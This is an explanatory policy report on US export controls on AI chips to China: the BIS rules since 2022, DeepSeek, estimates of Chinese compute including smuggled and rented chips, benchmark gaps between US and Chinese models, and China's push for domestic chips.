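# Can chip export controls preserve a US lead in military AI over China?

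## What do the controls restrict, and how are they meant to protect a military lead?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and to the machines, software and parts that factories need to make them. Two administrations have rewritten the details several times, but the stated purpose has changed less. It is to slow the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and so protect a US advantage in military technology.

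AI chips, or GPUs (graphics processing units), do many calculations in parallel. Developers need thousands of them at once to train a large model, which means adjusting its internal parameters using vast amounts of data. They need more chips for inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests. "Compute" means the computing power available for training and inference.

Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and AMD competes with it. Both companies are American, and neither owns a chip factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's processors, and memory manufacturers, mainly South Korean, supply the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. TSMC uses American, Dutch and Japanese machines. A chip bound for China may therefore never enter the United States, but US law applies to it because nearly every stage of its production depends on American technology.

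The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It decides which goods need a licence for which destination and keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that no one may sell US technology to without a licence.

### The October 2022 rule

The controls began with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect in stages from 7 October 2022. BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It also cited supercomputer calculations, which need not involve AI, for designing and testing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. BIS was also concerned about surveillance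 of Chinese citizens.

A chip fell under the rule if it met two conditions, one on processing power and one on interconnect speed. To measure processing power, BIS multiplied the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The result had to be at least 4,800. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length puts their speeds at different lengths on one scale. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. Commentators often shorten the limit to "300 trillion operations per second", which holds only for the 16-bit case. Interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, had to be at least 600 gigabytes per second. Training a large model spreads the work over many chips that must keep sharing results, so a fast link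 distinguishes data-centre chips from those for games consoles.

Sellers could still apply for a licence to ship such chips to China, but BIS applied a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement was a ban in practice. The requirement also covered non-American companies through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology.

### The A100, the A800 and the 2023 revision

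Nvidia's A100, the standard chip for training large models when the rule appeared, met both conditions and so needed a licence. Nvidia rates it at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the performance limit. Its link runs at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly at the bandwidth limit.

Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processor but a link slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. Its processing score was still 4,992, but the controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could sell the A800 to China freely. It made the H800 from its next-generation H100 in the same way, again cutting the link to 400 gigabytes per second. The slower link made large training runs harder to coordinate, but it did not slow each chip's AI calculations, and good engineers could work around part of the handicap. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later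 trained on H800s.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conceded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the original rule were nearly as capable of training models as those it covered. BIS dropped the interconnect condition, as it confirmed in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). From then on, a data-centre chip needed a licence if its processing score reached 4,800, regardless of its interconnect speed. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 also needed one if its "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, reached 5.92.

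The density test was meant to block the next likely workaround, which was to buy a larger number of smaller chips. If a designer cut an A100, which measures 826 square millimetres, into three equal parts, each part would score 1,664 on about 275 square millimetres. That is a density of roughly 6.0, so each part would still need a licence. Officials said the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. But both chips already scored above 4,800 and had been let through only by the interconnect condition, so the density threshold was not needed to capture them.

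BIS also created a lower tier, starting at a score of 2,400 for most chips, for which exporters had to notify the agency before shipping to China. Nvidia's next product for the Chinese market, the H20, scored 2,368.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | licence needed | licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | no licence | licence needed |
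| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | licence needed | licence needed |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | no licence | licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | no licence | no licence |

### Allen's account of the strategy

*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published in October 2022 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is still the clearest explanation of why people expected the controls to work. Gregory Allen wrote it while leading CSIS's work on AI governance.

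When news broke in September 2022 that the Commerce Department was blocking Nvidia and AMD from selling their best chips to China, critics objected that this would help Chinese industry. Chinese chip designers, they argued, could not win customers because their products were worse than Nvidia's, and could not improve their products because they had too few customers. A ban would give them Nvidia's Chinese revenue. Chinese data centres would suffer for a while, but China would end up with a stronger chip industry. Allen called this reasoning sound. A ban on chips alone would indeed have made little sense, and the defence of the policy rests on what BIS added in October.

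Three more restrictions brought the rule to four chokepoints, places in the supply chain where American companies were hard to replace. The first was the chips themselves. By one estimate, Nvidia then had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, partly because programmers write for its chips using CUDA, software that a rival would have to reproduce. The second was electronic design automation, the software engineers use to lay out billions of transistors. Three companies dominated that market, all headquartered in the United States, though Siemens of Germany owned one of them. A Chinese designer might pirate the software, but the foreign direct product rule barred factories anywhere in the world from making the resulting high-end chips.

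BIS also restricted the equipment China would need to make advanced chips itself, covering tools for advanced memory and for logic chips at roughly the 16-nanometre generation and below. China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, had only just reached mass production at 14 nanometres, about eight years after Intel. Earlier US policy had tried to keep China two generations behind. Allen read the new rule as an attempt to push China below the level it had already reached, since advanced factories depend on American suppliers for spare parts and on-site engineers as well as the original machines. The fourth chokepoint was the components Chinese toolmakers would need to build substitutes for those machines. Allen judged the American advantage in these components the most durable of the four.

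If the restrictions on tools and components fail, the original objection applies in full, because Chinese chipmakers will have both a protected market and the means to supply it. Chinese factories had anticipated the rule and bought far more equipment than they immediately needed, which Allen already saw as a sign of trouble. Nobody yet knew how much difference the stockpile would make.

#### Why the ban covers civilian buyers

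A narrower policy would have barred sales to the PLA without restricting sales to Chinese internet companies. One reason Allen's CSIS paper gives for rejecting it is military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of making civilian technology available to the armed forces. If the military can always use the best commercial AI, a sale to a commercial company is potentially a military sale. BIS had also said in the rule that military-civil fusion makes it harder for sellers to tell what a product is for.

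The other reason is experience with an earlier ban. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. Direct sales ended, but the university obtained the banned chips through shell companies and used them to build new world-leading supercomputers.

The Xeon case is good evidence that military buyers can get around a military-only ban, but weaker evidence that a national ban works, because a shell company can also register in Singapore or Malaysia. Under a national ban, military buyers can no longer use the easiest disguise, posing as an ordinary Chinese company, and must find chips that someone has already smuggled or resold. Allen had no figures in 2022 for how many chips they get that way.

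#### A threshold that stays still

Allen also noted that the administration intended to keep the performance limit fixed, so that the gap would widen as chips outside China improved. In 2022 the limit was just below the performance of Nvidia's A100. Nvidia's B200, which reached customers about two years later, scores about 36,000, or seven and a half times the limit. This approach works only as long as Chinese factories cannot make chips above the limit in quantity and Washington does not raise the limit.

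#### The weaknesses Allen listed

Allen supported the policy but identified several gaps in it. The rule covered American companies' data centres in China but not Chinese companies' data centres elsewhere. Allen suggested that Chinese cloud companies could order 10 percent more chips than they needed at dozens of foreign sites and smuggle the surplus home. The Entity List was updated too slowly. It omitted Cambricon, a leading Chinese designer of AI chips whose customers included suppliers to the military, and a shell company can change its name within days. Allies had not joined the controls, although European and Japanese firms hold strong positions in the supply chain. Allen thought that perhaps the most important gap was that BIS had little new money for a much harder job, while the profits from evading its rules had grown enormously.

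Allen also warned that China would expand in older types of chips, which the controls did not cover, and that a Pentagon research agency might be paying for open-source design tools that Chinese firms could use.

The United States and its allies have dealt with some of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Cambricon on the Entity List in December 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced equipment controls in 2023. In October 2023, BIS closed the gap for overseas subsidiaries, at least on paper, by requiring a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. A Chinese company could no longer freely buy advanced chips in Malaysia, for example, but it could still rent them there.

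### The rules since 2023

In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), added two dozen kinds of chipmaking equipment to its controls and put about 140 more organisations, most of them Chinese, on the Entity List. The memory rule added another obstacle to China making its own AI chips, since a Chinese factory that produces a good processor still needs HBM to turn it into a competitive AI chip.

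In January 2025, in its final days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide, tiered licensing system for AI chips and added new controls on the trained parameters of some advanced models. Industry and several US partners protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally withdraw most of the rule until November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

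The US government tightened and then loosened its controls on individual chips. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that the H20, which the company had designed to stay under the limits, needed a licence, and this stopped sales. In July it reversed that decision. Then, after meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licence applications for the H200 case by case. The chip has the same processing score as the H100, more than three times the limit set in 2022.

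#### Has China admitted the H200?

Reports from 2026 on exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China seem to contradict one another, mainly because the situation kept changing. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Beijing was approving imports one at a time, and each company had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance of up to about 100,000 chips outside the mainland.

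The latest account, AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), reported on 18 November that Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to reduce its dependence on US technology, had withheld approval for large imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October and has since stopped shipping them, without saying why or for how long. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, and the chips sell for tens of thousands. Most of the Hong Kong stock must therefore be unsold or belong to another quarter's accounts, unless the count is wrong.

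Only a small number of the licensed H200s have reached Chinese companies, and Beijing has been at least as much of an obstacle as Washington. This makes it hard to attribute all of China's chip shortage to US controls.

#### Remote access

The administration eased sales of the H200 while tightening the rules on renting chips remotely. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could use advanced chips in a foreign data centre over the internet, because the controls covered shipping chips but not remote access to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this in a rule that took effect on 19 November. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule.

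Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined processing score of 12,000,000, equal to about 760 H100s at about 15,800 per chip. (Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total rated processing power.) Sites that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the licence requirement by splitting a cluster between buildings. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS also made claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements, which the law firm considers contestable.

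The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American buyers, because BIS sees a higher risk that chips sent there will be passed on to forbidden destinations. One suspected case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities are investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

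BIS wants the rule to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on US chips, according to wording quoted in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule's success depends heavily on what exporters and data centres find out about their customers, including who owns them. Shell companies pose the same problem, and BIS is now asking private firms in a dozen jurisdictions to solve it.

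Congress has been pressing for tighter controls. By mid-November 2026, the House had passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler to extend export controls to remote access, but it had not become law. The Senate's measures were still proposals, according to ABC News. One would let Congress review licences for advanced chips, another would have the Commerce Department track chips after sale, and a third would compel allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to match US restrictions on equipment. The controls therefore rest on rules that an administration can change by itself, as the H20 and H200 decisions showed.

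### From chips to military capability

These rules all assume that the controls leave China with fewer advanced chips and therefore less compute, that less compute leads to weaker Chinese AI models, and that weaker models lead to weaker military AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security came close to stating this reasoning in 2023, when it justified the wider limits by the danger that additional chips would train frontier models, the most capable of their time, with uses in unmanned combat systems, target recognition, missile guidance and cyberattack. Simulating nuclear and hypersonic weapons uses compute directly for weapons design, so that concern doesn't depend on the quality of Chinese AI models.

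Each step in the argument compares China under the controls with how it would have done without them. Neither Chinese progress nor an American lead is therefore enough to show whether the controls work, since China might have progressed faster without them and American companies might have outspent their Chinese rivals anyway. Any step can also fail on its own. Smuggling, renting and domestic production can supply chips despite the rules. Better methods can get more out of the same compute, and Chinese developers can learn from models that others publish. An army may have an excellent model but no good way to use it, or may need only a small one that runs on ordinary hardware inside a drone.

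The word "lead" has three meanings here. A lead in compute is a larger stock of usable AI chips, which analysts can estimate in H100-equivalents. A lead in models means that the best American systems outperform the best Chinese ones, and people usually express it in months. A lead in fielded military capability means that the AI American forces have in service works better in operations than the PLA's, but outsiders can observe very little of this on either side. BIS's rules directly affect only the lead in compute, while their stated purpose concerns the lead in fielded military capability.

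## How large is the compute gap, and what did DeepSeek show about it?

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known company owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in steps before it answers. A week later DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in one day. DeepSeek appeared to have built a leading model with $5.6 million worth of computing, when many people had assumed that doing so took enormous numbers of Nvidia's best chips, which China could not buy.

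That figure comes from DeepSeek's technical paper on V3, the general-purpose model on which it built R1. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, the H100 variant that Nvidia made for China. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.576 million. A cluster of 2,048 chips would take about 57 days to run that many chip-hours.

The sum covers only the final training run, not salaries, data, earlier experiments or the cost of setting up the data centre. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor consulting firm citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. About 30,000 of those chips were H20s, which do about 15 percent as many calculations as an H100, so the 50,000 amount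 to roughly 24,500 H100-equivalents. That is still about twelve times the size of the cluster in the 57-day example.

Both figures can be right. The smaller one is the price of renting chips for one training run, and the larger one is what a company paid for its equipment. The mistake in January 2025 was to compare DeepSeek's single run with the total spending of American companies.

### Did scarcity make DeepSeek more efficient?

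Two days after Nvidia's fall, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), which argued that the controls might be speeding China up. It said American engineers had little reason to economise because they could always add more chips, while Chinese engineers had to find ways to train good models with less computing power. Once China could make leading chips of its own, it would have both the hardware and the more efficient methods.

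DeepSeek's engineering supports part of this. The analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that many of its techniques are suited specifically to the H800's slow link to other chips, so its engineers were clearly responding to the hardware they had.

It is harder to show that the handicap left China better off. High-Flyer came from high-frequency trading, where engineers compete over billionths of a second, and by mid-2022, before the chip controls began, it already had more than 10,000 A100s. Only four other Chinese companies had as many. Engineers find efficient methods by trial and error on large clusters, so DeepSeek may owe as much to having those chips early as to the later shortage. Its savings also fitted an existing trend. The research institute Epoch AI had estimated that better algorithms and model designs were improving AI performance about threefold a year for a given amount of compute.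 Because DeepSeek published its techniques, American companies were soon adapting them.

The policy researchers Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang explained why such techniques need not close the gap. They say better methods have an "access effect", which lets a company with few chips reach a given level of AI, and a "performance effect", which lets a company with many chips go further. If a new technique cuts the compute needed for any result to a tenth, a company with 2,000 chips can do what used to take 20,000, but one with 200,000 can do what used to take two million, so the gap between them is still a hundred to one.

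Some algorithms even favour developers with more compute, because their benefit grows with the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which one design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient.

Dario Amodei, who heads the US developer Anthropic, made a similar argument in his January 2025 essay "On DeepSeek and Export Controls". He wrote that companies put their efficiency gains into training smarter models, so they spend more. He concluded that the controls mattered as much as ever, because they would help determine whether China could get the millions of chips he expected the most powerful systems to need. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Amodei had a commercial interest in that conclusion.

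The access effect still matters to an army that needs a certain level of AI capability for a job. Efficient methods let it reach that level sooner, no matter how far ahead the leader is by then.

Heim and Huang also thought it was too early to call the controls a failure. For DeepSeek's purposes, the H800 performed much like the H100, and the US did not ban its export to China until October 2023. Chinese companies were still running data centres they had filled before the ban, and the real test of the controls would come when they had to expand. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had already said: "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips."

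Liang also said that DeepSeek needed four times the computing power for comparable results, which Heim and Huang present as a compute disadvantage. But part of that fourfold gap is a twofold gap in data efficiency, and needing more compute for the same result is a sign of weaker methods, however many chips a company has. This is a problem for the Brookings argument, because it suggests that scarcity had not yet put Chinese engineers ahead.

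Gregory Allen of CSIS, who had set out the case for the controls in 2022, acknowledged in March 2025 that DeepSeek's success partly reflected their failures. Former officials told CSIS that the US government knew by December 2022 that Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips were undermining the policy, but did not act until October 2023. Allen thought the controls could still help the United States stay ahead if Washington prevented large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. He thought both would be "exceedingly difficult", and that even then the controls could only slow China down.

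### Counting China's chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of about seven to one. The estimate is based on customs records and data on domestic production, and China's share includes the chips it makes itself.

This is a count by location, so it misses the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The newsletter ChinaTalk tried to count everything that Chinese companies can use, wherever it is. The breakdown in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* looks like this:

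| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Without the rented chips, the total is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. That is 9 percent of the roughly 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold by the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 10 percent. Adding the rented chips raises China's share to 14 percent and narrows the gap to about five to one. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, also came to about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk acknowledged that this second estimate involved a good deal of guesswork and that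 both estimates could be wrong.

The compute gap looks widest when chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them and leaves smuggled chips out of the Chinese total. Counting by owner also credits the US with the many data centres its companies own in other countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts China's projected ownership of compute in 2026 at less than 5 percent of America's.

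These totals compare chips only by their rated speed. The H20 counts for little in H100-equivalents, but its fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at running trained models. The totals may overstate what Chinese chips can do, since ChinaTalk doubts that they all deliver their promised performance. Smuggled Nvidia chips come without Nvidia's support, which could make large clusters of them harder to keep running.

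#### Smuggled chips

By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). This would be about a third of the country's compute. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the high end, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of how much compute has been smuggled into China. For the first, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of this. US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI reduced the total to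 allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gave about 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each one handles and got about 700,000.

The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI used a detection rate of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Other estimates add less support than they appear to because they share a source. ChinaTalk's figure extends an earlier calculation by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, and Epoch AI's estimate of dealers' sales draws on the same work.

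Trade statistics provide a more independent check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, and Malaysia is only one route. A total in the hundreds of thousands is therefore plausible, and Washington has so far failed to meet Allen's first condition.

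#### Rented chips

Rented capacity is even harder to count, because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese companies. These companies could legally rent advanced chips abroad until the remote-access rule of November 2026. Tencent, for example, signed a $1.2 billion contract with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). ByteDance was arranging to use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. A B200 does about 2.5 times as many calculations as an H100, so ByteDance's chips alone come to about 90,000 H100-equivalents.

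King estimates a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents and thinks the true number is probably near the bottom. The lower figure comes from reported rentals. The upper figure is everything a Chinese customer could conceivably rent. To calculate it, King started with all 20 million sold and subtracted chips that nobody offers for rent, chips sold to China and chips that leading US developers use.

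The chips at DayOne Nusajaya, a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor, amount to 584,000 H100-equivalents, and their owner is unknown, according to Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*. If Chinese tenants used all of them, that would equal more than half of ChinaTalk's median estimate for rented compute.

Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest models, according to the Carnegie Endowment. This is evidence against ChinaTalk's suspicion that rented chips are too far from China to be suitable for large training runs. The distance matters little because during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre.

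#### What a Chinese buyer pays

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its compute at 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and less than ByteDance's 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would provide. The estimate is based on the site's cooling equipment, company statements and the efficiency of the chips. Epoch AI also followed the construction in satellite images, where blurred fans on the cooling towers show that a building is in use.

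Epoch AI's figures also imply that each unit of compute at Horinger takes about 2.6 times as much money and power as at Nusajaya, which uses Nvidia chips. Smuggled Nvidia chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The controls are therefore a burden on Chinese buyers, but a company that pays double for its chips still gets half as many for the same money, which is too small a loss to explain a sevenfold gap. American companies must also be spending far more, unless supply is so short that Chinese companies couldn't get more chips by spending more. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), though this leaves out Chinese state funding.

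The chips that Chinese companies bought before October 2023 also make up a smaller share of the world's AI computing capacity each year. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months, so Heim and Huang's test is now under way.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese developers trail American ones by months, not the years one might expect given how much less compute they have. Since 2023 the best Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind the best American ones, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI's index of model capabilities.

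The most detailed government test produced a similar result. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the US frontier. CAISI (2026) used a method from school testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, treating a model's chance of solving a task as dependent on the difference between the two. It then plotted ability against release date to find how much earlier American models had reached DeepSeek's level.

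On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 had matched American models only two months old. CAISI's result differs because it chose different tests. V4 scored 97 percent on a mathematics competition, against 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44 percent against 78. CAISI is not a neutral judge, because it belongs to the department that enforces the export controls. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check its set-up.

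These results also explain why some reports describe the gap as nearly closed. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 percent by October. When most models can solve most of the questions, their scores bunch near the top, and a gap of a few percentage points can hide a large difference on harder work.

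Hacking, which has military uses, is one such case. In July 2026, British and American government testers asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious result, while the leading models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But K3 did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and Moonshot planned to publish the model's parameters.

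The latest estimates of the overall lag vary. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months. CSIS judged DeepSeek's models in early 2025 to be comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024, so the lag has changed little in nearly two years.

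#### Why so much less compute costs only months

Better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. Epoch AI rates Horinger at 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> 8-bit calculations per second. If its chips sustained 40 percent of that speed, they would complete 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in about 18 days. In principle, a Chinese company with the right algorithms could therefore train such a model on domestic hardware.

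Finding those algorithms also takes compute, because researchers must test many ideas that fail. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Running finished models takes even more. In early 2025 Heim and Huang estimated that this uses 60 to 80 percent of an AI company's compute, and noted that the same capacity generates training data for later models. A company short of chips must serve fewer customers or run fewer experiments, and either choice can slow its next model.

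Chinese developers can make up some of this loss by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. CSIS had warned in 2025 against dismissing DeepSeek as an imitator, since researchers at US universities had reproduced some of its results. But to the extent that distillation explains the short lag, Chinese developers depend on access to American models. Heim and Huang pointed out that leading US companies keep some of their best capabilities private. Comparisons of public models do not measure that part of the American lead.

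## Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Many critics of the controls accept that they hurt China at first, but expect them to eventually strengthen China's chip industry and reduce US influence over it.

The argument that the controls help China's chipmakers starts with demand. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips have to buy someone else's, which gives local chipmakers a captive market. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made this case in May 2025. According to ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, the controls give Chinese companies a stronger incentive to replace US suppliers and a bigger market to do it in. Sales in that market then fund better chips, and according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, Chinese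 products need only be "nearly as good" to earn the money for the next round of investment. The software improves too, because engineers who have to use Huawei's chips find the faults in the programs that run on them.

American companies also lose sales that would have helped pay for research, and the US government loses leverage, because a threat to cut off supplies works only on a buyer who depends on them. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) warned that strict controls would shut US suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market and let increasingly capable Chinese chips take their place.

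Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that the controls speed up China's own chip industry. When Congress questioned him in December 2026, he defended licensed sales as a way to preserve US influence and said that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest in these sales, but critics outside the company make much the same argument.

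They also have some good evidence. Huang says the United States has lost its edge in China's market for advanced AI chips now that Chinese competitors have become "giants", according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). After Washington stopped sales of the H20, Huawei passed Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Brookings says the Chinese company Zhipu used only Chinese chips for its GLM-5 model. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

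Leading Chinese developers still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use domestic chips mainly to run them. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips, but it could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia's chips.

### What China was doing before 2022

China's effort to make its own chips is much older than the controls. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund of 139 billion yuan in 2014 and another of 204 billion in 2019. The Communist Party's Central Office had also ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to remove all foreign technology within three years. According to CSIS, Huawei was preparing to supply them in 2020 with an AI chip made by TSMC. The first Trump administration then cut Huawei off from TSMC, and Nvidia got the business. That early control set back China's effort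 to replace American AI chips.

Beijing continues to support its domestic chip industry when US sales resume. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, calls this a "portfolio approach", in which China invests in domestic production while its companies use the best foreign chips they can get. Officials have told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half of their tools domestically. Bresnick expects Beijing to continue this strategy regardless of what the current rules allow, because Washington could cut off supplies again at any time. Beijing's refusal to approve large imports of the H200 in 2026 fits this account.

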